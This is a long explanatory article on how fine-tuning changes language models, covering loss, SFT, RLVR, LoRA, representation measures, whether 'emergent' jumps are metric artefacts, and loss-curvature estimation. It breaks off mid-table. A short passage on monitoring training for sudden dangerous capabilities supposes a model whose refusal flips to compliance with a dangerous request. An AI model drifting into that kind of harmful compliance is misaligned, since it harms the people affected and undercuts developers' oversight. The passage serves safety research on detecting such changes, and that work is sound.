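# Sharp transitions in fine-tuning, and what loss curvature, layer similarity and effective rank reveal about learning

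## What fine-tuning changes and what can be measured while it runs

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained language model further, on a narrower dataset or reward than those used in pretraining. For instance, developers fine-tune a general text predictor to answer questions or to do better at mathematics. Fine-tuning usually takes far less data than pretraining, but it can change a model a great deal, including in ways developers did not intend.

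To follow a run, researchers save copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at chosen steps and compute statistics from these copies, called checkpoints. Loss curvature measures how sharply the model's error bends upward around the current weights. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two versions of a layer represent the same inputs. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which a layer's activity varies. Some researchers hope that a sudden change in one of these measures marks the moment when a model learns or loses something. Researchers have not settled whether fine-tuning has such moments, and most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

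### From logits to loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a tokenizer may split "jumps" into "jump" and "s". For any stretch of text, the model outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary. The walk-through in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) assumes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the output there is a list of 32,000 numbers. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

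$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The training algorithm then compares the prediction with the token that came next in the data. The cross-entropy loss for that prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct token. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first token was correct and 2.41 if the third was. A model that gave each of 32,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.4. The training loss is the average over all predicted tokens, and gradient descent lowers it by moving the weights a small step against the gradient of this loss.

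Gradient descent on the logits themselves would raise the right token's logit in proportion to $1-p$ and lower every other logit in proportion to its own probability. If the first token was right, one full step takes the logits to 2.33, 0.76 and −0.09, and the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.26. Real training has to change the logits through the weights. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), the model's last projection, which is far narrower than the vocabulary, typically cannot reproduce the ideal change in the logits.

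### How developers fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token loss as pretraining to example answers. A pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions about capitals. After SFT, it answers the question. As Lambert (2025) explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers mask the prompt tokens so the model learns to predict responses and not user queries. They also use a lower learning rate than in pretraining, typically by one to two orders of magnitude. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT.

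In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own answers instead of imitating examples, and an automatic checker scores them. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the method under this name. For a mathematics problem, its checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the known solution. A correct answer receives a reward of 10 and a wrong one receives 0. Training makes the better-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. If the sampled answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong, comparing their scores doesn't show which answers to make more probable. Lambert notes that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time.

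Developers also choose which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose scaled product is added to it. The result is $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is the scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds 16.8 million weights, $B$ and $A$ at a LoRA rank of 8 together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. LoRA limits only the rank of the change, $\gamma BA$. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (2025) points out that the sum may still be a full-rank matrix.

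### Weights, representations and behaviour

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, representations and behaviour. The weights are the model's coordinates on the loss surface, whose height is the loss, so changing them moves the model across that surface. The representations are the vectors of activations that each layer produces for a set of inputs, and the behaviour is the text the model outputs. The changes in the weights cause the other two, but the sizes of the changes need not match. For example, an answer can go from right to wrong after a small change in the weights, and every answer can stay the same after a large one.

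Loss curvature describes the weights and the loss around them, while CKA and effective rank describe representations. None of the three measures behaviour directly, so researchers have to test it separately. If a run changed only the model's last projection, every layer beneath it would keep the same activations. CKA against the original model would stay at 1 and effective rank would not change, though the model might now answer every question differently. Representations can also change without affecting behaviour, as when a layer acquires a large new component that later layers ignore. Curvature is somewhat more closely related to behaviour because the loss depends on the model's predictions, but only for the dataset the researcher picked. Curvature also describes how the loss would change if the weights moved, rather than what the model outputs now.

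### The activation matrix and its directions

To compute CKA or effective rank, researchers collect a layer's activations in a matrix. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared models of 1 to 32 billion parameters before and after SFT. For their dataset-level measures, they ran 1,000 test inputs from each benchmark through both versions of each model and averaged each input's token vectors into one vector. Each layer of each model has its own matrix, with one row per input and one column per dimension. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns.

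Each row of the table can be pictured as a point, and the rows together as a cloud. In a layer with two dimensions, for example, four inputs might give the points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which form a cross twice as wide as it is tall. The singular values of the table measure how far the cloud extends along its main directions, which in this case is $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83, horizontally and $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, vertically. Rotating the cross by 30 degrees changes every entry in the table but leaves the singular values unchanged. Flattening the cross onto the horizontal line reduces the second singular value to zero, because the points now lie along one direction even though the table still has two columns.

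Eigenvalues play a related role for square matrices. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. Loss curvature is described by a square matrix called the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. If the example matrix were the Hessian at a minimum of a loss with two weights, the loss would curve three times as strongly along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). For activations, the corresponding square matrix is the Gram matrix, which records how similar the layer's activations are for each pair of inputs. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, 8 and 2 for the cross.

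LoRA and full fine-tuning also change the singular directions of weight matrices differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the leading directions before and after training. LoRA had introduced "intruder dimensions", strong directions that resemble none of those in the pretrained matrix, and full fine-tuning had not. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) adds, citing the same line of work, that adjusting the intruders' singular values restores pretraining behaviour, which is decent evidence that the intruders cause forgetting. Yet *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes instruction-tuning experiments in which LoRA shifted the model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did. I see no contradiction, since the experiments measured different things, and which method changes the model less depends on what is measured.

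### What the average loss hides

Training loss takes the least computation to monitor during a run, and for many purposes it is enough. But it is an average, so it can hide abrupt changes. For example, a dataset might contain a hundred groups of examples, each depending on a different skill. If the model learns the skills one after another, and each group's loss falls from 3 to 1 within ten steps, the average loss falls in a straight line from 3 to 1 over 1,000 steps, at 0.002 per step. If the model loses an old skill just as it learns a new one, the average stays flat for ten steps, which few people would treat as a reason to stop the run.

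There is good evidence that a smooth loss curve can conceal abrupt learning in models trained from scratch. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) followed the loss of each training example separately. They also split each change in loss among directions in weight space, using the Hessian's leading eigenvectors at successive checkpoints, and then grouped examples whose loss dropped at the same time along the same direction. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their plain loss curves recovered the positions of the digits, but only the split curves also recovered the skill of carrying a digit. These results don't show how often fine-tuning works this way.

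*Tulu 3* shows that an average score can hide gains and losses during fine-tuning. RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score only from 64.4 to 64.8, but its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6, and its average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. These scores are from the start and end of the stage, so they cannot show whether either change was sudden.

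Training curves also cover only the training task. An SFT run on mathematics can wipe out a skill that no mathematics answer requires, and the loss will not show it. The average reward in RLVR has the same limitation. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects that can accompany a rising score, including a model becoming less likely to decline to answer when it should and its confidence matching its accuracy less closely.

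### The hope of catching a change in time

Much of the interest in watching training closely comes from AI safety. Developers test checkpoints for dangerous capabilities, but a capability may appear after these tests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that if this can happen after only a little more training, a clean result at an intermediate checkpoint is weak evidence about the final model. Internal measurements might reveal a sudden unwanted change during training, perhaps before it shows in behaviour. Developers could then roll back to an earlier checkpoint or change the data.

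Barez and colleagues describe what this would require: monitoring a chosen quantity, setting its acceptable range in advance, intervening when it leaves that range, and testing the model again afterwards. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out all of them at scale. Nearly all of the early-warning results are also retrospective. Researchers already knew what the model had learned when they searched the saved checkpoints for the signal that preceded it.

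More basically, sceptics doubt that a model acquires a capability at a specific moment. Training might instead strengthen the part of the network behind that capability a little at every step. Some evidence from small models trained from scratch is consistent with this. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples long before it generalizes to new ones. Its test performance stays flat for a long time and then jumps, but the mechanism that generalizes grows gradually during the plateau.

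People who expect sudden changes can accept all of this and still reply that a part can grow steadily without its effect growing steadily. If the logit of a dangerous answer rises by 0.1 per step while the logit of a harmless refusal stays at 2, a model that always outputs the highest-scoring token will refuse when the dangerous answer's logit is 1.9 and comply when it is 2.1. They also don't need to claim that every dangerous capability arrives suddenly, but the sudden ones are the hardest to anticipate.

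The disagreement affects how to design a monitoring tool. A tool that detects only jumps would miss a mechanism that grows evenly, whereas one that measures the mechanism's strength could give warning well in advance. But this requires knowing which mechanism to measure, and in the grokking experiments researchers found that out by reverse-engineering the trained network.

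## What counts as a sharp transition

Researchers use the word "transition" for at least four different claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. The weakest is that a score jumped between two checkpoints. A stronger one is that a continuous quantity, such as the loss on one kind of question, changed within a few training steps. A third is that runs differing only in their random seed end up in two separate groups. The fourth is that a phase transition occurred in the physicist's sense, meaning a change between distinct regimes of a system that becomes sharper as the system grows.

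### The evidence each claim needs

A researcher needs the two scores and an estimate of their noise to show that a score jumped. A model that can answer half of all possible questions correctly will score about 50 per cent on a sample of 200, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Two equally able checkpoints can therefore easily differ by 5 points if each answers a different sample. Scores also vary between neighbouring checkpoints, so a jump should be larger than the usual variation. Even a jump that large shows only that the score changed sharply, and the model itself may have changed slowly.

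To claim that a change was fast, a study needs a continuous measure, closely spaced checkpoints and a definition of "few steps". One way to define it is to compare the share of the change with the share of the run. Suppose a loss falls from 3 to 1 over 10,000 steps, and 1.6 of that drop happens within 500 steps. Then 80 per cent of the change took 5 per cent of the run. This is a sharp transition in the ordinary sense, whatever its cause. The cause may be the training schedule, because a higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step and can make the same change happen in fewer steps.

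Testing a claim about random seeds requires many runs, because each run gives only one outcome. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial values of untrained weights and the order of the data. With enough runs, a researcher can apply Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the distribution of outcomes is from the closest distribution with a single peak. If the outcomes split into two groups, we still can't tell when the groups separated, and they may have drifted apart over the whole run. If every run jumps at step 500, the final outcomes don't split into groups.

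Physicists describe a phase transition using a control parameter, which an experimenter varies, and an order parameter, which distinguishes the system's regimes. For boiling water, these are temperature and density. In a first-order transition, like boiling, the order parameter jumps. In a continuous transition, it grows from zero without a jump, and fluctuations become very large. A phase transition can therefore occur without a jump, and a jump alone isn't enough to show that one occurred.

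Physicists also check whether the change becomes sharper as the system grows. In a finite system, the change spreads over a range of the control parameter, and this range narrows with size. The same narrowing occurs in a majority vote. If each voter independently picks candidate A with probability 0.45, A wins about 16 per cent of elections with 101 voters and practically none with 10,001. At a probability of 0.55, A wins about 84 per cent of the small elections and practically all of the large ones. Narrowing alone is not enough either, since it occurs here even though the voters don't influence each other, whereas water boils because of how its molecules interact. For a neural network, a researcher would have to name both parameters, repeat the experiment at several model sizes and show that the change narrows.

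### A smooth improvement can look like a jump

Suppose a task has ten-token answers and is scored by exact match, meaning the model gets credit only if all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. The table shows $p$ at six evenly spaced checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Per-token accuracy | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens per answer |
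|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than 0.03 to exact match, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about 0.3. Someone who saw only the exact-match curve would therefore conclude that the model couldn't do the task at first and then learned it rapidly in the second half of the run. They might search the data between checkpoints 3 and 4 for a cause. If they saw only per-token accuracy for the same model, they would conclude that it learned fastest at the start and slowed down as it approached perfection.

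The slope of the exact-match curve is $10p^9$. One more percentage point of per-token accuracy therefore raises exact match by about 0.02 points when $p$ is 0.5, and by about 9 points when $p$ is 0.99. Longer answers delay the rise further. At a per-token accuracy of 0.99, the model gets 90 per cent of ten-token answers right but only 37 per cent of hundred-token answers.

A small test set makes the early part look even flatter. At the first checkpoint the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times out of ten. With 10,000 questions it would get about ten right, which is enough to show that its ability is low but not absent.

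The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in real answers they are not. In the extreme case, where each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match equals per-token accuracy, so any jump appears in both. Dismissing an observed jump as an effect of exact match therefore requires measuring per-token accuracy and checking that it rose smoothly. Exact match may also be the score people care about. A program with one wrong token may not run, so for someone who needs working programs, the model does become useful late and quickly.

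### Checkpoint spacing and logarithmic axes

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a researcher can time a change. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and a score is 0.1 at one and 0.9 at the next, the change may have taken ten steps or all thousand. In the table above, a researcher who had kept only checkpoints 3 and 6 would see exact match go from 0.11 to 0.90 without the scores in between. To time the change more precisely, the researcher can restart from the earlier checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, and save far more often.

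Averaging over runs can make a sharp transition look gradual. If five runs jump at steps 400, 450, 500, 550 and 600, their average climbs in small stages over 200 steps. Plotting the individual runs as well as the mean shows whether each run jumped.

A logarithmic time axis, which gives equal width to each tenfold increase in steps, can make a steady rise look like a jump. Suppose a quantity rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 100,000 steps. It reaches 0.001 at step 100, 0.01 at step 1,000 and 0.1 at step 10,000. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, the last 90 per cent of the rise occupies the final fifth of the plot, after a long flat stretch. The same axis can also make a sharp change early in training look gradual. A rise from step 10 to step 100 takes up a fifth of the axis, although it lasts less than 0.1 per cent of the run. Plotting checkpoints from steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and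 so on at equal distances has much the same effect.

### The argument that emergent abilities are a mirage

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these steep rises came from the metrics. Their argument is about scale, so each point on their curves is a separate, finished model.

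It starts from scaling laws, the observation that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model gets larger. For illustration, they assume the power law

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is a negative one. The loss is $-\ln p$, so the probability of the correct token, $p = e^{-L}$, rises smoothly too. The next premise is that researchers scored the models with metrics that distort this rise. Exact match raises $p$ to the power of the answer's length, and multiple-choice accuracy awards a point only when the correct option has the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues add that test sets were too small to tell weak models from incapable ones, and that there were too few large models to fill in the upper part of the curve. If all this is right, scores can shoot up with size while the models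 improve gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact match rose sharply with model size for the longer answers. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected from the power of $p$.

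For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had marked there appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match. For LaMDA, a Google model whose outputs were available, the jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gives to the options. They also deliberately produced jumps in image models. Networks that compress and reconstruct pictures improved smoothly with size, but the number of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped.

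These experiments show convincingly that a metric can create a jump, but they are much weaker evidence that metrics create all jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim large models can't have emergent abilities. They could query only four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which gives few points for telling a smooth curve from a bent one. The first premise is also less secure than it looks, because scaling laws describe the loss averaged over all kinds of text. That average can hide an abrupt change on one task, just as an average training loss can.

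The algebra also applies to training time, because $p$ can be a function of steps instead of parameters. The experimental results do not carry over as easily. For example, GPT-3's arithmetic improves smoothly with model size, but that isn't evidence about how it improved during training.

### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Several groups have since looked for sudden changes that remain when the metric is continuous. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they plotted the models' scores on 12 datasets against pretraining loss instead of model size. Scores on eight datasets improved from the beginning, but scores on the other four, which contain examination questions and mathematical word problems, stayed at chance until the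 loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

For two of the four, the examination datasets MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, and the bend remained. The Brier score gave a less clear result because it was already improving before the bend. They reply that a better Brier score need not mean better answers, and arithmetic supports them. With four options, a model that is always certain and right a quarter of the time has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 is no better at picking the correct option, but it scores 0.75 because it is less confident.

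This is a good reply to the claim that continuous metrics always remove the effect, but it shows a sudden onset followed by a gradual climb, not a jump. The points also mix scale and time, since some are checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart in the same run and others come from models of different sizes. Loss usually falls slowly late in pretraining, so a bend that looks sharp when plotted against loss may cover a long stretch of the run. A change that took 20 billion tokens could also happen entirely between two checkpoints.

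Variation between random seeds is another possible explanation of the jumps, and it partly supports both sides. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. They trained the models on problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on problems with 40. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well on the longer numbers and a group that did poorly. As models got larger, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

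Suppose a successful run scores 90, a failed run scores 5, and the success rate at six increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 45, 55, 70 and 90 per cent. The average score rises steadily through 14, 31, 43, 52, 65 and 82, but the most common score is 5 at the first three sizes and 90 at the last three. A researcher who trains one model per size will see a jump at the first size where the run happens to succeed, which may be a different size for another researcher.

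To check that exact-match scoring had not caused the split, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens. The two groups remained. They did find one abrupt change in the distribution itself. Models with fewer than three layers never succeeded, but a successful group appeared at three layers, well before most runs were succeeding.

In an experiment closer to fine-tuning, they also took the pretrained model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10 per cent, some runs stayed near zero and others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected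 from guessing. With more than 20 per cent, every run scored roughly 25 per cent or better. At the 10 per cent mixture, the dip test rejected a single peak in the distribution of MMLU loss across runs (p < 0.001), while the ordinary training loss had only one peak.

That split mostly reflects whether the model learned to answer with one of the offered options, and much less whether it knew the subject. The bend that Du and colleagues found on MMLU might partly reflect the same thing. The Qwen experiment also isn't ordinary fine-tuning, because replacing the last layers erases part of what the model had learned. Like the addition experiment, it compares runs at their end, so it can't show whether any of them changed suddenly during training.

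*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) provides the clearest reply to the metric argument. The researchers mixed biographies of invented people into web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on it, mostly from scratch. They then tested whether the models could complete sentences about each person's birthplace, employer and other details. Models with 410 million parameters memorized almost nothing when biographies made up 30 per cent or less of the mixture, but got 80 per cent of the facts right when biographies made up 40 per cent. When the mixture was fixed and model size varied, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose steeply. The transitions also appeared in validation loss, which has no built-in threshold.

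More training barely helped below the critical mixture. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mixture with 20 per cent biographies for 16 times as long as usual, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it lowers the overall loss most. For example, one more unit of capacity might lower the loss on web text by 0.3 and the loss on biographies by 1. If biographies are 20 per cent of the mixture, the unit lowers the overall loss by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 when used on web text and by 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 when used on biographies, so the model uses it on web text. At 25 per cent, the reductions are 0.225 and 0.25, so the model uses it on biographies. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so extra capacity lowers the web text loss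 by less, and the switch to biographies happens at a lower percentage. The theory predicts a power law linking the critical percentage to model size, and their experiments agreed with it.

This is a good candidate for a phase transition, since the control parameters are explicit and the theory predicts where the threshold should be. The results don't yet show that the transition gets sharper as models get larger. The 70-million-parameter models improved more gradually above their threshold than the 410-million-parameter ones, but the larger models also had four times as many biographies to learn, and Gu and colleagues varied the larger models' mixture in steps of 10 percentage points instead of 5.

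The mixture results also describe differences between separate runs. A developer watching one run below the threshold would see a flat score and no transition.

The debate so far has been about the shape of curves. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They think better evidence would be a compact mechanism inside the model that explains the ability, and an intervention on it that changes the behaviour. By that standard, they say, most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue remain untested. The standard is demanding, but it suits cases like grokking, where the score curve alone doesn't show that the mechanism is growing.

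### Several measures breaking at once

If a single metric can create a jump, one might hope to confirm a transition by finding several metrics that jump together. Hong and Hong (2025) rely on this reasoning in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, and their experiment does follow changes over time within a run. They trained a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters from scratch on a small collection of Shakespeare, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split them into words and marked a word as correct if it occurs in the training text.

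They report a break at epochs 230 to 250 of a 600-epoch run. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. They also cut the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each window. From these counts they calculated the index of dispersion,

$$D = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean count and $\sigma^2$ its variance. For events that occur independently at a constant rate, counts follow a Poisson distribution and $D$ is 1. In the experiment, $D$ for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, and $D$ for incorrect words did the reverse. Hong and Hong read this flip as a change from scattered successes to regular, structured usage. Because continuous and independent measures broke together while the loss curve stayed smooth, they conclude that the model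 underwent a reorganization resembling a phase transition.

An increase in the share of correctly spelled words can produce the reported flip without any structure in the text. A window always holds 21 words, so the count can never exceed 21, and the Poisson distribution is the wrong baseline. If each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of its neighbours, the count of correct words has mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$, so $D = 1-p$ for correct words and $D = p$ for incorrect ones. As the share of correct words rises from 10 to 90 per cent, $D$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones.

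Hong and Hong's other window measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the whole distribution of counts is from a Poisson distribution. It behaves the same way. For correct words it would rise from about 0.003 to about 0.75 as $p$ goes from 0.1 to 0.9, and for incorrect words it would fall by the same amount. These measures are not independent, because both window measures follow from the share of correct words, and the vocabulary counts and word lengths come from the same generated text. If spelling improves quickly, all of them should change together.

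A steady rise in $p$ would not explain why $D$ for correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the break, or why the divergence peaked at the same time. Words may have clustered for a while, for instance because the model was repeating itself. Shuffling the generated words and recalculating $D$ would test this, since shuffling keeps the share of correct words but destroys any clustering.

The way they generated the text is also a problem. They describe their default as greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable character. A slight change in probabilities can then switch the output, as with the refusal that flips to compliance in the previous section, and here it can also alter everything that follows. This seems to fit one of their own examples, in which the frequency of "you" rose sharply as the fragments "y" and "yo" declined. If the probability of "o" after "y" rises from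 0.49 to 0.51, and one other character has the rest of the probability, greedy decoding goes from never writing "yo" to writing it every time. Even if the measures are continuous functions of the text, the text itself depends on a threshold. Plotting the probability of "o" at each checkpoint would show whether the model changed as abruptly as its output did.

The timing of the transition is also imprecise. Hong and Hong place the break at epochs 230 to 250, but they describe epoch 300 as approaching the transition and epoch 350 as within it. The growth in correct vocabulary speeds up between epochs 250 and 400, which is a quarter of the run. Their evidence supports a fairly rapid change in what a very small model writes when trained from scratch, but it doesn't establish a phase transition. That would require comparing models of several sizes, which they leave to future work.

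### A phase diagram from internal measurements

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, come closer to the physicist's procedure because they measure representations instead of generated text. For each document and layer, they compute how distinguishable the document's tokens are from those of other documents, and in how many directions the tokens vary. A model therefore traces a path across a two-dimensional map as a document passes through its layers. The paths of eight trained models all ended in one small region. Most paths of 156 untrained networks drifted away from it, towards either collapsed representations or noise. Song and colleagues call these two regions phases, treat the training step as the control parameter and interpret the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B, an open model, as a transition from one phase to the other.

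The separation is striking, but Song and colleagues drew the boundary using the positions of trained and untrained networks, so it is partly a matter of definition that a trained model lies on the trained side. The separation alone also doesn't show that the crossing was sudden. The two regions overlap in a band, which Song and colleagues expect to narrow in deeper networks. A phase transition requires this kind of sharpening with size, but they have not yet measured it. Treating training step as a control parameter is questionable too, because a model at step 5,000 is usually still changing, whereas an experimenter can hold water at 90 degrees and wait for it to settle.

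Even if the interpretation is right for pretraining, fine-tuning starts from a model that is already in the trained region, so a sudden change during fine-tuning would have to be a different kind of transition.

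## Loss curvature: definitions, estimates and confounders

Loss curvature can jump during fine-tuning even when the model has learned nothing new, because it depends on the learning rate, the direction of the update and the scale of the weights as well as on the data. It still seems promising for detecting sudden changes, since it is continuous and doesn't depend on how the model's answers are scored.

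### From the Hessian to critical sharpness

For a small change $d$ in the weights $\theta$, the loss is approximately

$$L(\theta + d) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Sharpness is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most steeply.

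The loss $L = (100x^2 + y^2)/2$ forms a long valley, steep in the $x$ direction and gentle in the $y$ direction. Its Hessian is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1 at every point, so the sharpness is 100 everywhere.

An optimizer moves in only one direction at a time, and the loss may curve much less in that direction. If the next update takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\Delta$ the update direction, the directional sharpness is

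$$\lambda_{\text{dir}} = \frac{\Delta^\top H \Delta}{\Delta^\top g}$$

In plain gradient descent, $\Delta$ is the gradient. Directional sharpness is then an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each corresponding eigenvector. At the point (0.01, 1) in the valley, the gradient is (1, 1), so both eigenvalues have equal weight and the directional sharpness is 50.5. At (0, 1), the gradient is (0, 1) and the directional sharpness is 1. The two points are only 0.01 apart and have the same Hessian, but their directional sharpness differs about fiftyfold because the updates point in different directions.

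Critical sharpness is measured by testing which learning rates raise the loss, without computing second derivatives. The critical learning rate $\eta_c$ is the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss, and critical sharpness is $\lambda_c = 2/\eta_c$. The 2 comes from the approximation above, in which a step changes the loss by $-\eta\,\Delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \Delta^\top H \Delta$. This change becomes positive once $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\text{dir}}$, so critical and directional sharpness are equal wherever the approximation is exact. In the valley, the critical learning rate is 0.0396 at (0.01, 1) and 2 at (0, 1).

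Because critical sharpness concerns a single step, it can change quickly even when the loss surface does not. Suppose gradient descent starts from (0.01, 1) with a learning rate of 0.03. The first step lowers the loss from 0.505 to 0.490 but overshoots the valley floor, taking $x$ from 0.01 to −0.02. The gradient is now (−2, 0.97), which points mostly across the valley, and the directional sharpness is 81. The next step raises the loss to 0.523.

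Papers also define these terms differently. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) takes $\Delta$ to be the whole change in the weights during fine-tuning and divides $\Delta^\top H \Delta$ by the squared length of $\Delta$. Doubling $\Delta$ leaves that value unchanged but doubles $\lambda_{\text{dir}}$ as defined above, so numbers from the two definitions aren't comparable. In some papers, "curvature" is unrelated to the loss and means the bending of the path that a text's successive tokens trace through activation space. For example, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) turns by 90 degrees.

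### Estimating curvature with forward passes

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. Researchers can instead find its largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that this can take hundreds of iterations and may not converge. Fast attention code often lacks the second derivatives these products need. Most earlier studies therefore used models with roughly 10 million parameters.

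Kalra and colleagues estimate critical sharpness with a line search, which only has to evaluate the loss at trial points along the update direction. The search starts with a guess for the learning rate. If a step at that rate would not raise the loss, the search doubles the guess until the loss rises. Otherwise, it halves the guess until the loss no longer rises. The critical learning rate then lies between the last two values. The search repeatedly tests the midpoint of this range and discards one half, until the lower end is within a sixteenth of the upper end. The table shows the search at (0.01, 1), where the loss is 0.5050, with a first guess of 0.03.

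| Forward pass | Learning rate tried | Loss after the step | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.4905 | above 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.5668 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.5173 | 0.03 to 0.045 |
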